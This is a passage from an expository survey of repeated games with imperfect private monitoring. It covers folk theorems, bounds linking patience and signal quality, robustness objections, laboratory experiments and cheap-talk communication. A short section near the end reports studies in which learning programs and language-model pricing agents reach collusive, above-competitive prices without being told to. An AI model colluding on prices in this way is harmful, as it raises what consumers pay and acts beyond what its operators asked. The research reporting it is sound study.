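Yamamoto (2012), in *Characterizing Belief-Free Review-Strategy Equilibrium Payoffs under Conditional Independence*, extended the folk theorem to prisoner's dilemmas with any number of players. Several players must act together to punish another, so they set aside some phases to signal their intentions through their actions. Yamamoto also showed that the equilibrium payoffs can still be achieved when the signals are slightly correlated, which answers the objection that signals are almost never exactly independent.

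### Correlated errors and other games

Strong correlation between the players' signals is harder to handle. Sugaya (2012), in *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, compares a round to a day and a phase to a year. If a cooperating player produces a good signal on 60% of days, the other player expects about 219 good signals in a year and cannot demand many more than, say, 250 without punishing honest players too heavily. Late in the year, a player whose signals are correlated with the other's may infer that the count has already passed 250 and would then defect for the rest of the year.

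Correlation does less harm if it has a single source. *Repeated Games with Correlated Private Monitoring and Secret Price Cuts* (Matsushima, 2002) considers two firms whose sales both depend on whether demand is in a boom or a recession, which neither firm can observe. Suppose a firm has medium sales with probability 0.3 if its rival keeps to the agreed price and 0.4 if the rival undercuts it, in both booms and recessions. Only the chances of low and high sales vary with demand. The firm can then monitor its rival by counting only the rounds with medium sales. The rival may infer from its own sales that there is a recession, but it learns nothing about the count from this.

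Such an event almost always exists if each firm can distinguish enough levels of sales, relative to the number of demand conditions and the number of prices the rival can choose. If no single level works, the firm can combine several and count each with a certain probability. Matsushima concludes, contrary to Stigler, that two sufficiently patient firms can sustain full collusion even though they cannot talk and can cut prices in secret.

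In 2006, Johannes Hörner and Wojciech Olszewski proved a folk theorem for general games, but only with almost perfect signals. In many of these games, belief-free equilibria cannot achieve all the payoffs the theorem covers. In the earlier example of a customer and a seller, belief-free equilibria allow a total payoff of at most 3.67, whereas Hörner and Olszewski's strategies can come arbitrarily close to 4.

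These strategies also divide the game into phases, and at the start of each phase every player is indifferent between a generous plan and a harsh one. During a phase, however, the players can be nearly certain of what the others have seen, so they can coordinate almost as they would under perfect monitoring. A phase has to last several rounds so that the players can punish a deviation for long enough to cancel its gain.

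The folk theorem remained unproved for general games with signals that were neither nearly perfect nor nearly public. Kandori, whom Sugaya quotes, described the problem in 2002 as "one of the best known long-standing open questions in economic theory". Sugaya (2022) proved the theorem for two players in the published version of *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*. It holds for all but exceptional signal structures, provided that each player has enough possible signals. The players need neither messages nor a public random draw.

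In a two-player prisoner's dilemma, the proof in the 2011 draft requires at least six possible signals for each player, so it does not cover simple models with two-valued signals. Matsushima's theorem covers these models if the signals are independent.

Sugaya solves the problem of correlation by splitting each phase into several reviews. After each review, the player who is counting sends a message about whether the other player has already exceeded the target. If so, the other player may defect for the rest of the phase, and a fixed penalty ensures that they gain nothing from having been lucky. The players send these messages through their actions, so they sometimes misread them.

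This creates a new difficulty, because a player who changes its action reveals something about what it has seen. The other player can draw conclusions from the change, and each then has to consider what the other has concluded. To stop this regress, Sugaya makes the messages reliable, but less reliable than the evidence from a whole review. For a review of T rounds, the chance of misreading a message shrinks exponentially with √T, while the chance of a badly wrong inference from the review shrinks exponentially with T. A player who sees the other behave unexpectedly therefore attributes this to a misread message and keeps to its plan.

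### Punishment as a statistical test

A review resembles a statistical test of whether the other player has kept to the agreement. *Test-then-Punish*, by Capitaine and colleagues, explicitly bases a repeated-game strategy on such tests. The players agree on the probability with which each will take each action, keep testing whether the observed actions fit these probabilities, and punish permanently if a test fails.

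Suppose two players agree to cooperate with 90% probability in each round, choosing at random each time. Because the agreement allows some defections, a single one doesn't show that a player has broken it. A simple test starts with an evidence score of 1, multiplies it by 5 after each defection and by 5/9 after each cooperation, and concludes that the player is not complying if the score reaches 20. Each multiplier is the probability of that action for a player who cooperates half the time, divided by its probability for a player who complies. If the player complies, the expected score is 1 after every round, so the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. If the player cooperates only half the time, the test detects this in fewer than 10 rounds on average.

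Tests of this kind limit the risk of ever punishing an honest player, even over an infinite game, but Capitaine and colleagues' version deters only players who deviate in the same way in every round. Their alternative, which tests batches of rounds separately, deters any pattern of deviation but does not limit the risk of false punishment over the whole game. Both versions use a looser definition of equilibrium than usual, which lets players disregard very unlikely histories.

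Monitoring in this model is public. Everyone sees every action, but not the probabilities with which the players chose them. All players can therefore calculate the same score and begin punishing in the same round. With private signals, each player would run a separate test without knowing the others' results, and a player whose test indicated a deviation would again have reason to think it was a false alarm.

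### Patience has to keep up with the noise

The folk theorems assume that, for signals of a given quality, the players are as patient as necessary. They therefore do not establish how much real players, who have a given degree of patience, can cooperate.

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, proved a limit that applies at any given discount factor:

deviation gain ≤ √[δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance].

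This limit holds for any player and any deviation, in every Nash equilibrium with imperfect monitoring, whether the signals are public or private. It would hold even if a neutral mediator collected all the signals and privately advised each player on what to do, so players cannot avoid it by using a cleverer strategy.

The terms are averages over the whole game, with later rounds discounted.

- The deviation gain is what a player would gain per round, before any punishment, by deviating in a particular way. In the running example, a player who cooperates in a share q of rounds and switches to constant defection gains 0.25q.
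- The factor δ/(1 − δ) is the weight of all future rounds relative to the present one. It is 19 when δ is 0.95.
- Detectability measures how much the deviation changes the probabilities of the signals. For each possible signal, one takes the change in its probability as a fraction of its original probability, squares it, and averages the squares using the original probabilities.
- Payoff variance measures how much the player's payoff varies from round to round in equilibrium.

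With a two-valued signal, defecting instead of cooperating lowers the probability of a good signal from p to 1 − p and raises that of a bad signal from 1 − p to p. The fractional changes have sizes (2p − 1)/p and (2p − 1)/(1 − p). Squaring and averaging them gives a detectability of

(2p − 1)²/[p(1 − p)].

Detectability is 7.1 at an accuracy of 0.9 but only 0.0016 at 0.51. If the player cooperates only in a share q of rounds, the average detectability of constant defection is multiplied by q, because the player would have defected in the other rounds anyway.

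The proof has three steps.

1. A signal can deter a deviation only if the player's future payoff depends on it. By a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz), the expected future loss from deviating is at most the square root of detectability times the variance in future payoffs that the signal creates. A weak signal must therefore create a large variance.
2. Each new round of signals has to create more variance of this kind. The variance in what players expect to earn can come only from variance in what they actually earn, so the total cannot exceed the discounted variance of their payoffs.
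3. Averaging over all rounds gives the bound.

Even in the first step, weak signals require large changes in future payoffs. To deter a single defection in the running example, a signal with an accuracy of 0.9 has to move the player's average future payoff up or down by about 0.005, while a signal with an accuracy of 0.51 has to move it by about 0.33. The players could not keep making changes of 0.33 round after round, because a player's payoff in any round lies between −0.25 and 1.25.

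This limited range also caps the payoff variance at 1.5²/4 = 0.5625, which would require payoffs to be at the two extremes equally often. Putting this into the bound at an accuracy of 0.51 gives

0.25q ≤ √(19 × 0.0016q × 0.5625).

Squaring both sides and dividing by q gives 0.0625q ≤ 0.0171, so q is at most about 0.27. Neither player can cooperate in more than about 27% of rounds, whatever strategies they use.

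Even this figure is too high, because payoffs cannot vary so much if both players mostly defect. In the running example, the two players' payoff variances add up to at most 1.625 times the sum of their cooperation rates. Adding the players' two inequalities shows that this sum of cooperation rates is at most 0.79 times itself, so it must be zero, and the players cannot cooperate at all at this accuracy and discount factor.

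The same method gives limits for more accurate signals. Since g = l, the players' average payoff equals their average rate of cooperation, so each entry in the last column is also a limit on payoffs.

| Accuracy of signals | Detectability | Upper limit on average cooperation at δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.0016 | 0% |
| 0.515 | 0.0036 | 57% |
| 0.52 | 0.0064 | 72% |
| 0.55 | 0.040 | 95% |
| 0.6 | 0.17 | 99% |

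Players may be unable to reach these limits. At accuracies of 0.55 and 0.6, for example, the belief-free strategies fail, and the phases of a review strategy would be too long for a relationship that lasts 20 rounds on average. The bound does not show whether some other strategy would work.

More patience relaxes the limits. At an accuracy of 0.51, the bound allows some cooperation once the relationship lasts about 25 rounds on average, and 95% cooperation at about 480 rounds. If patience is measured by δ/(1 − δ), halving it has the same effect on the bound as halving detectability, so more of one can make up for less of the other.

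Earlier bounds allowed the deviation gain to grow in proportion to 1/(1 − δ) because they were derived by looking at one history at a time. Sugaya and Wolitzky average over the whole game and reduce this growth rate to the square root of 1/(1 − δ). If a strategy makes the future depend heavily on one round, it has less scope to motivate players in other rounds. Making the relationship four times as long therefore only about doubles the largest deviation gain that players can resist.

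A partial converse shows that the bound captures the right trade-off. If the signals are public, with a separate signal about each player, and no signal is too rare, a folk theorem holds once detectability is large enough relative to 1 − δ. But the gap between the two results is wide. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's example, a prisoner's dilemma with g = l = 1 and very short rounds, an average payoff of 0.9 requires detectability to be at least twice 1 − δ, while their construction requires it to be about 340 times as large. They do not prove a converse for private signals without a mediator.

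### Acting more often

Players cannot always escape these limits by meeting more often. Shorter rounds reduce the time between a deviation and its punishment, and raise the discount factor per round towards 1. Under perfect monitoring, this is as good as a lower interest rate. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) showed that under imperfect monitoring, a lower interest rate always makes more cooperation possible, but shorter rounds and faster reporting of signals always make less possible when the interest rate is already low.

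The reason is that players learn less from a shorter round. Where noise builds up steadily over time, as it does when many small disturbances affect a price, the amount by which a signal's accuracy exceeds the 0.5 of a coin toss shrinks with the square root of the round's length. If a signal has an accuracy of 0.9 over a full round, this margin is 0.4, and it falls to 0.2 when the round is cut to a quarter of its length.

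The table shows this for two very patient partners who see one public signal and always act alike. Their best payoff from steady cooperation is 1 − 0.25(1 − p)/(2p − 1), as in the earlier example.

| Looks per original round | Accuracy of each look | Best payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.81 |
| 16 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.55 | No steady cooperation |

With 64 looks, the formula gives a negative payoff. The partners have so many chances to react to a false alarm that punishing often enough to deter cheating would lose them more than they gain from cooperating. Yuliy Sannikov and Andrzej Skrzypacz found the same problem in 2007 in a model of two firms that sell identical goods, choose their output and see the same noisy price. As the firms adjust their output more and more often, collusion becomes impossible.

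The partners would do better to collect the 64 signals and look at them only at the end of the original round. For the same reason, review strategies gain from waiting.

Sugaya and Wolitzky's bound hardly changes when the players act more often, because detectability and 1 − δ fall together. Dividing each round of the running example into four reduces an accuracy of 0.51 to 0.505 and raises the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.987. The simple limit on cooperation rises only from 27% to 28%.

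Some signals keep their value in shorter rounds. Suppose an accident occurs in 10% of rounds if both partners comply and in 50% if one cheats. In rounds half as long, the chances are roughly 5% and 25%, so an accident is still five times as likely when one partner cheats. The best payoff stays at about 0.94.

### Larger groups

Adding players has a similar effect to shortening the rounds if the amount of monitoring stays the same. Suppose one inspector checks one randomly chosen member of a group each round and never makes a mistake. A member gains 0.25 by cheating for a round and, if caught, loses a payoff of 1 in every later round. With δ = 0.95, the discounted loss is 19, so the threat deters cheating if 19/N is at least 0.25, where N is the number of members. This holds for groups of up to 76. A group twice as large would need either a second inspector or members who give the future twice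 as much weight.

Sugaya and Wolitzky's result, mentioned earlier, generalizes this relationship. It shows that large groups cannot cooperate if the signals carry too little information per player relative to the discount rate. They measure this information by channel capacity, the most the signals can convey about the players' actions in one round. They also prove a near-converse, a folk theorem that holds if the signals identify individual players' actions well enough.

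Members of many groups see only an aggregate signal, such as a market price or the total catch of a fishery. If the group is large and the signal is noisy, one person's deviation makes almost no difference to what anyone sees, whereas without noise even a small deviation would change the total and reveal that somebody had cheated. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* expresses this with differential privacy, a concept that computer scientists developed to protect individuals' data. Signals are differentially private if a change in one player's action can only slightly alter the probability of any set of signals.

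If the signals are private enough in this sense and the discount factor is fixed, the players must play close to an equilibrium of the one-shot game in every round. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would nearly always defect unless the gain from defecting was very small. The result covers both public and private monitoring, though with private signals the players may also correlate their actions.

Cooperation is even harder for large groups that can only punish everybody together, as in a price war. Sugaya and Wolitzky find that these groups need much more information or patience to cooperate than groups that can punish members individually.

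## Whether the strategies are robust and whether people play them

A folk theorem establishes that strategies with the desired payoffs exist. But players might abandon those strategies if the real game differed slightly from the model, and people might cooperate in a quite different way. Theorists have found that most of the strategies for independent private signals are fragile in at least one respect. Laboratory subjects do cooperate, but they don't follow the equilibrium strategies.

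### Small shocks to payoffs

Under generous tit-for-tat, a player has to defect after a precise share of bad signals, despite being indifferent between defecting and cooperating. In 1973, John Harsanyi proposed a general explanation of why an indifferent player would randomize in the right proportions. In his account, each player's payoffs vary slightly from one occasion to the next, and only that player knows by how much. The player therefore nearly always prefers one action, but the choices look random to anyone who cannot see the variation. Theorists call an equilibrium purifiable if games with such variation have equilibria that approach it as the variation shrinks.

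Generous tit-for-tat does not fit this explanation because, as Wolitzky's argument about small changes in taste suggested, players would stop responding to old signals. In the running example with an accuracy of 0.9, a player cooperates if the shock in favour of cooperating is greater than

0.25 − 0.95 × gap,

where the gap is again the difference between the other player's cooperation rates after good and bad signals. The player's own last signal does not appear in this condition.

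Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2008), in *Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, studied Ely and Välimäki's strategies in a version where players remember only the previous round and see each other's actions perfectly. For almost all distributions of the payoff shocks, no equilibrium with one-round memory approximates these strategies. But in the second version of their working paper, they also report that if players can use the whole history, any equilibrium in which they always choose both actions with positive probability is purifiable.

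A player needs a reason to cooperate more readily after some events than after others, and a longer memory lets its partner provide one by rewarding cooperation slightly more after those events. The partner's behaviour then depends on what happened two rounds ago, and the partner needs a reason for that too, so behaviour must also depend on the round before that. Under perfect monitoring, both players know all these events, but with private signals a player does not know what its partner saw, so the positive result does not carry over directly.

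### How defectors can take over

One way to justify an equilibrium is to treat it as a convention in a large population whose members meet in pairs. If a few people try something else and do better, others will copy them and the convention will disappear. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if it is a best reply to itself and earns more against any other equally good reply than that reply earns against itself.

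Belief-free equilibria do badly on this test because they make so many strategies equally good replies. In the running example, every strategy, including permanent defection, earns the same payoff against generous tit-for-tat. The table gives the average payoff of the strategy in each row, at an accuracy of 0.9.

| | Against generous tit-for-tat | Against permanent defection |
|---|---|---|
| **Generous tit-for-tat** | 0.967 | −0.193 |
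| **Permanent defection** | 0.967 | 0 |

If 10% of the population always defects, the defectors average 0.870 and the rest average 0.851. Defectors earn more however many of them there are, so they eventually take over the population. Once everybody defects, a few people who try to cooperate earn less by doing so.

Heller proves that a belief-free equilibrium is evolutionarily stable only if the players play an equilibrium of the one-shot game in every round. He concedes that evolutionary stability may be too strict a test, because it also rejects the only equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, a plausible prediction of average behaviour. He therefore proposes a much weaker test, which an equilibrium fails only if a series of invasions can lead from it to an evolutionarily stable strategy, with each new strategy doing strictly better than the last in any mixture of the two. In the prisoner's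 dilemma, belief-free equilibria fail this test too, because the population can move first to a strategy that defects whenever defecting is one of the optimal actions, and then to permanent defection.

Other strategies for independent signals have the same weakness. Heller shows that Bhaskar and Obara's belief-based equilibria fail the weaker test and sketches an extension of his result to review strategies. Strict equilibria pass it, including some that rely on strongly correlated signals, such as Kandori's weakly belief-free example. Players can also achieve stable cooperation by sending each other messages. It is an open question whether players with independent signals can sustain stable cooperation without messages. Heller points out that the answer matters for antitrust law, because if they cannot, colluding firms in such markets need to talk to each other.

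The objection applies to populations in which people copy whatever earns more, so it may not apply to two particular firms or governments. The incentive to copy defectors is also weak at first. If 1% of the population always defects, the others earn only 0.002 less per round than the defectors.

Heller also cites a result by Takuo Sugaya and Satoru Takahashi, however, that in general only belief-free equilibria remain equilibria after small changes in how the signals work. Together, the two results suggest that permanent defection is the only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma that withstands both kinds of change.

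### Players who simplify the past

A firm that sees its sales to the nearest unit will probably not have a separate plan for every possible figure. It might treat sales below 1,000 as bad and all others as good. Pęski (2012), in *An anti-folk theorem for finite past equilibria in repeated games*, studied players who simplify in this way. At each date, they sort their possible private histories into finitely many classes and treat all histories in a class alike. These classes can depend on events from long ago.

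He makes two further assumptions. The first is that each player's payoffs are subject to small private shocks, as in the work on purification. The second is that there are infinitely many signals, which are continuous in the sense that they cannot be divided into two groups that lead to clearly different beliefs about the other players. Under these assumptions, the players play an equilibrium of the one-shot game in every round, however patient they are. In the prisoner's dilemma with small shocks, the only one-shot equilibrium is mutual defection.

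To see why, suppose that over a range of shocks a firm cooperates when its sales are at least 1,000 and defects when they are lower. Take two shocks in that range, one more favourable to cooperation than the other. The firm cooperates when its sales are just above 1,000 and the shock is the less favourable one, but defects when its sales are just below 1,000 and the shock is the more favourable one. Yet it learns almost the same thing about its rival from either sales figure, so if cooperating is worthwhile in the first case, it must be worthwhile in the second. A rule with a sharp cutoff therefore cannot be optimal for every shock. An optimal response would have to change gradually with sales, which would require infinitely many classes.

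Pęski shows that each assumption is needed, since cooperation can survive if any one of them is dropped. Requiring infinitely many signals looks artificial, because sales come in whole units and instruments have limited precision, so he also proves an approximate version for finitely many signals. If the signals are fine enough and the players use few classes, they play close to a one-shot equilibrium. This version is weaker when players are patient, because it then needs finer signals.

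The theorem does not apply to independent signals. A player's own action affects what the other player is likely to have seen, so with independent signals its beliefs after cooperating can differ clearly from its beliefs after defecting, whatever signal it receives. Timing also matters, because if a player learns the shock to its next payoff together with its latest signal, and can consider the two jointly, its action may depend on what happened in the last round but on nothing earlier.

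### One strategy for every degree of patience

The strategies described so far were mostly designed for players who know the discount factor exactly. Cavounidis and colleagues instead require a strategy to remain an equilibrium at every discount factor above some threshold. They call this a Blackwell equilibrium, after the mathematician David Blackwell, who introduced a similar criterion for individual decisions in 1962.

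Players may be unsure how long their relationship will last or what future interest rates will be. A firm or country also consists of many people, some more patient than others. The strategies in a Blackwell equilibrium are optimal for all of them if they are patient enough. Grim trigger meets this requirement under perfect monitoring. In the running example, it is an equilibrium at every discount factor from 0.2 upwards.

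With independent private signals, however, permanent defection is the only Blackwell equilibrium outcome in the prisoner's dilemma. The proof starts like Matsushima's but allows players to randomize.

1. Suppose the players do something other than follow a fixed sequence of actions, and consider the first round in which a player randomizes or responds to its private history.
2. All earlier actions were fixed, so with independent signals the player's beliefs are the same whatever it has seen. If it sometimes follows one plan and sometimes another, both plans must be equally good.
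3. The difference between the payoffs of the two plans has the form d₀ + d₁δ + d₂δ² + …, where d₀ is the difference in the current round, d₁ the difference in the next round, and so on. In a Blackwell equilibrium, this sum must be zero at every discount factor above the threshold. A power series that is zero over a whole interval has only zero coefficients, so d₀ must be zero.
4. The player must therefore be indifferent between its actions in the current round alone. In the prisoner's dilemma this is impossible, because defecting always pays more in the current round. The players must follow a fixed sequence after all, and since nobody responds to anything, both defect.

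Generous tit-for-tat illustrates the third step. In the running example, defecting instead of cooperating changes a player's payoff by 0.25 − δ × gap, which is zero at only one discount factor for any given gap. If the gap is set for δ = 0.95, a player with δ = 0.94 should always defect and one with δ = 0.96 should always cooperate.

The result does not apply to some other games. In the hawk-dove game, two players each choose between fighting and yielding, and the one-shot game has an equilibrium in which each player fights half the time. Cavounidis and colleagues have the players yield in odd rounds. In even rounds, each player fights after a signal that the other fought, and otherwise randomizes so that they fight half the time overall. The players are then indifferent between fighting and yielding within the even round itself, however patient they are. A player who fights in an odd round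 faces a fighting opponent 94% of the time in the next round, which deters any player with a discount factor above 0.8.

The requirement is very strong, because the same strategy has to be exactly optimal whether the relationship is expected to last 100 rounds or a million. The result is a serious problem only if players exploit every small advantage rather than settle for nearly optimal behaviour. At δ = 0.94 or 0.96, a player who uses the gap meant for 0.95 could gain only about 0.003 per round by switching to the better action, compared with an average payoff of about 0.97. Cavounidis and colleagues leave open what happens when private signals are correlated.

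### Cooperation in the laboratory

All four objections concern players who calculate exactly or learn to do so. Aoyagi and colleagues tested how people behave under different kinds of monitoring. Their 206 subjects at New York University played a prisoner's dilemma with g = l = 0.36, which continued after each round with probability 0.9. One group saw the partner's actions exactly. A second saw public signals, one about each player, with an accuracy of 0.9. A third saw independent private signals of the same accuracy. The experimenters added random variation to the payoffs under perfect monitoring so that the groups differed only in what they could see. Each subject played several repeated games, each with a new partner.

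The table gives the cooperation rates in the last four games, as reported in the 2015 working paper.

| | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| All rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |

Subjects with private signals cooperated just as much as those with perfect monitoring. Their overall rate was lower than with public signals, but the difference was not statistically significant. They did not cooperate only out of kindness to strangers, since their opening cooperation rate was 26 percentage points higher than the rate Aoyagi and colleagues estimated from earlier experiments for a one-shot game with these payoffs. Partners also coordinated, choosing the same action 66% of the time with private signals, compared with 72% under perfect monitoring.

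Subjects did not face the problem that drives Matsushima's theorem, which would otherwise make these results surprising. Because 39% of subjects defected in the opening round, a bad signal in that round could reflect a real defection rather than an error. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a partner had cooperated was only 15% after a bad signal, so subjects had good reason to take it seriously. Aoyagi and colleagues note that differences in strategy across a population can serve the same purpose as the random choice in Sekiguchi's construction.

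Private information still hinders cooperation in other settings. Aoyagi and colleagues describe an experiment by John Duffy and Jack Ochs in which subjects met a different member of a small group each round. They saw their current partner's action perfectly but not what happened in other pairs. Cooperation collapsed, even though it could have been an equilibrium.

### How subjects respond to bad signals

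The next table gives the share of subjects in the same experiment who cooperated, depending on what they had done and seen in the previous round.

| Previous round | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated, good signal | 95% | 92% | 92% |
| Cooperated, bad signal | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| Defected, good signal | 22% | 47% | 35% |
| Defected, bad signal | 11% | 14% | 11% |

Subjects with private signals responded to bad signals, but not all of them retaliated immediately. After a good signal, they cooperated 92% of the time if they had just cooperated and 35% if they had just defected. As a group, then, they did not play generous tit-for-tat, in which a player's choice does not depend on their own last action.

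The two-state strategy described earlier also makes players continue what they were doing, but it calls for much smaller reactions to signals than subjects showed. With these payoffs, a cooperating player should start to defect after about 5% of bad signals, but subjects did so after 53%. Averages can mislead here because they combine subjects who never forgive with subjects who always do.

Aoyagi and colleagues therefore estimated which strategies individual subjects used by finding the mixture of 15 candidates that best fitted their choices. With private signals, the most common strategy was permanent defection, at 27%. In the next most common, at about 20%, the player keeps a running score between −2 and 2, adding a point for each good signal and subtracting one for each bad signal, and cooperates if the score is zero or more. This strategy resembles a very short review. Another 10% used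 a version of grim trigger that starts only after three bad signals in a row, while only 1% used ordinary grim trigger.

Strategies that can overlook a single bad signal made up 51% of the total with private signals and 33% under perfect monitoring. This difference was not statistically significant in the working paper. In the published version, Aoyagi and colleagues (2019) nevertheless conclude that people use more lenient and more complex strategies when monitoring is imperfect, and that this reduces the effect of the noise.

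Kayaba and colleagues varied the accuracy of private signals to test the prediction that players should retaliate more when signals are less accurate. They recruited 224 students in Tokyo and gave half of them signals with accuracy 0.9 and the other half signals with accuracy 0.7. The payoffs had g = l = 0.22, and the games lasted 30 rounds on average. The last two rows compare the observed gap between cooperation rates after good and bad signals with the gap that generous tit-for-tat requires.

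| | Accuracy 0.9 | Accuracy 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the opening round | 90.5% | 74.8% |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 84.5% | 59.8% |
| Cooperation after a good signal | 92.4% | 72.6% |
| Cooperation after a bad signal | 56.0% | 43.7% |
| Observed gap | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Gap required in equilibrium | 0.24 | 0.47 |

The required gap doubles when the signals get worse, but the observed gap fell slightly. Cooperating cost 0.22 per round. If partners responded as these averages suggest, cooperating brought an expected benefit of 0.34 in the next round when signals were accurate, but only 0.14 when they were poor. Subjects with poor signals would therefore have earned more by always defecting, yet they cooperated in 60% of rounds.

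One explanation is that subjects respond to how likely their partner is to have defected. Given the opening cooperation rates, when accuracy is 0.9, the chance that a partner cooperated in round one is 99% after a good signal and 51% after a bad one. When accuracy is 0.7, the chances are 87% and 56%. A bad signal is weaker evidence of defection at the lower accuracy, so someone who punishes only probable defectors will react to it less.

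Kayaba and colleagues put the share of generous tit-for-tat players at roughly 60–80%, but this includes people who ignored their signals, such as those who always cooperated. Without them, the share is 53% with accurate signals and 59% with poor ones. Although many subjects retaliated at random, only 13% with accurate signals and 5% with poor ones had a gap near the equilibrium value, which would make their partner indifferent.

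The two research teams also disagree about why subjects don't punish some bad signals. Aoyagi and colleagues think many subjects wait for more evidence, while Kayaba and colleagues think it is more common to react to each signal with a certain probability. They disagree partly because they considered different strategies. Aoyagi and colleagues included none that randomize, and Kayaba and colleagues left out the running score. Even in the Tokyo experiment, strategies that wait for several bad signals had a share of 38% when signals were accurate but only 21% when they were poor. The theory of review strategies suggests the opposite pattern, since people should collect more evidence when each signal is less reliable.

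### When shared or correlated signals help

*Private Monitoring Revisited* (Xu and Zheng, 2024) repeated the comparison between types of monitoring with several payoff tables. Subjects were more likely to cooperate with public signals than with private ones only when cooperation was costly relative to the benefit it gave the partner. In those games, they were also more lenient and more forgiving when the signals were public.

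This may explain why the earlier experiment found so little difference. Cooperating there gave the partner 3.8 times what the cooperator gave up, and in the Tokyo experiment the ratio was 5.5. At such ratios, people may find cooperation attractive enough to manage without a shared history. The laboratory results are therefore weaker evidence about relationships in which the ratio is lower.

In *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) tested whether people can exploit correlation between signals. Both players in a pair saw the same two signals, one about each player's action, and each signal was correct with probability 0.8. In one treatment the signals were independent. In the other they always matched if both players had chosen the same action, so a mismatch proved that one player had defected. Players could then cooperate fully by punishing only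 a mismatch and ignoring matching signals, even two bad ones. Given the payoffs and a continuation probability of 0.8, cooperation could be an equilibrium only in the correlated treatment.

Many subjects understood the structure, and an estimated 56% used strategies that respond to mismatches between the two signals, mostly by defecting forever after the first one. Suppose a subject cooperated, then saw a bad signal about the partner but a good one about themselves. This proved that the partner had defected if signals were correlated, but not if they were independent. Subjects were less forgiving when they had proof, cooperating again 33% of the time in the correlated treatment and 79% of the time in the independent one. Average cooperation in the last three games was still almost the same, at 78% with correlated signals and 79% with independent ones. About three quarters of subjects in the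 independent treatment seemed to cooperate whatever they saw.

The subjects in this experiment could chat before each game, which may have made them more trusting. The signals were also public, so the experiment tests whether people can reason about correlated evidence, but not whether they could do so if each saw only one of the signals.

### Software agents

Computer programs now set many prices, and they might follow the theory more closely than people do. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, placed learning programs in a market like Green and Porter's. The programs estimated the long-run profit from each choice by trial and error. They had no instructions to collude and could not communicate, but they learned to collude after enough practice. They punished low prices with temporary price wars, even when weak demand had caused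 the low prices.

Language models can reach similar results with far less practice. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that pricing agents built on these models quickly arrived at prices above the competitive level without being told to collude.

Neither experiment reproduces Stigler's problem, because the learning programs all saw the same market price and the language-model agents saw each other's past prices. If signals were private and independent, a program that learns from its own profits would have little to guide it towards generous tit-for-tat, because a player facing that strategy earns the same on average however it responds to bad signals.

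## What communication adds

So far, each player has had to infer what the other saw, but players could also tell each other. A trader who receives a disappointing delivery could say so, and both traders could then start a punishment in the same round. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk because sending them does not directly affect payoffs and nobody can verify them. A player may therefore lie about what it saw, so messages help only if players have a reason to tell the truth.

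### How players can trust the reports

Two papers published together in 1998, Compte's *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring* and Matsushima and Kandori's *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, let players announce their private signals in public. Everyone hears the same announcements, so players have a shared history on which to base punishments, much as they would with a public signal.

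Obara (2005), in *Folk Theorem with Communication*, explains why players make honest announcements in both papers. A player's report never affects that player's own payoff, so nobody gains by lying. Suppose three traders, A, B and C, receive signals of accuracy 0.9 about one another, and a trader gains 0.25 by cheating for a round. If C reports a bad signal about A, A pays B a fine of 0.3125, the amount that deterred cheating in the earlier example with public signals. C neither pays nor receives this fine. In the same way, A's report determines what B pays C, and B's report determines what C pays A. If B's report determined what A paid B, B would always report a bad signal.

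This method needs at least three players. Compte also had players keep their signals to themselves for many rounds and then announce them all at once, which reduces the payoffs lost in deterring cheating, as in a review strategy. He proved a folk theorem for three or more players who are patient enough, covering payoffs above those of a one-shot equilibrium. He also showed that two players can almost always come close to an efficient outcome.

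As with review strategies, the delay causes trouble if signals are correlated. Obara's solution for two players uses the correlation. A player's report affects its own payoff, but a false report would probably fit poorly with the other player's report, which would lower the liar's payoff. When two reports conflict, nobody can tell which player lied, but Sugaya points out that the players can still deter lies by punishing both with a long run of one-shot equilibrium play.

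In larger groups, messages also have to reach everybody. Benso (2025), in *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games*, studies players who can see and talk to only their neighbours in a network. Patient players can sustain the full range of payoffs if the network stays connected when any one player is removed. Otherwise, the result fails for some games. In a chain of three players, the middle player can lie to one neighbour about the other. In a ring, news of a cheat can travel in both directions, so a single liar cannot suppress it.

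### Sales that should match

These results show that patient players can cooperate if they talk, but not that they need to talk. Matsushima and Kandori acknowledged this, and Sugaya later proved a folk theorem showing that very patient players can cooperate without messages. In *On Communication and Collusion* (2016), Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna asked instead what messages add when the players' patience is fixed.

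In a two-firm version of Stigler's market, each firm's own sales are a very noisy guide to the other's price. But while both firms charge the same price, their sales are closely correlated, so a good month for one is usually a good month for the other. A secret price cut weakens this correlation.

Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Communication and cooperation in repeated games*, attribute this to random variation in buyers' search costs. If prices are equal, a buyer who shops around has no reason to switch. If one firm has cut its price, the number of buyers who discover the cut varies from month to month, and each one who switches adds to that firm's sales and subtracts from the other's.

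The firms can exploit this with simple messages. Both charge the monopoly price, then announce at the same time whether their sales were high or low. If the announcements match, they continue to collude. If not, they start a price war.

The table gives an extreme case, in which each firm's sales are high half the time whatever either of them charges.

| | Both keep to the agreed price | One secretly cuts its price |
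|---|---|---|
| Both have high sales | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Only the first has high sales | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Only the second has high sales | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Both have low sales | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Chance that sales do not match | 0.02 | 0.40 |

Without messages, these firms cannot collude, however patient they are. A firm's sales carry no information about its rival's price, so a price cut cannot affect what the rival does later, and both firms cut their prices.

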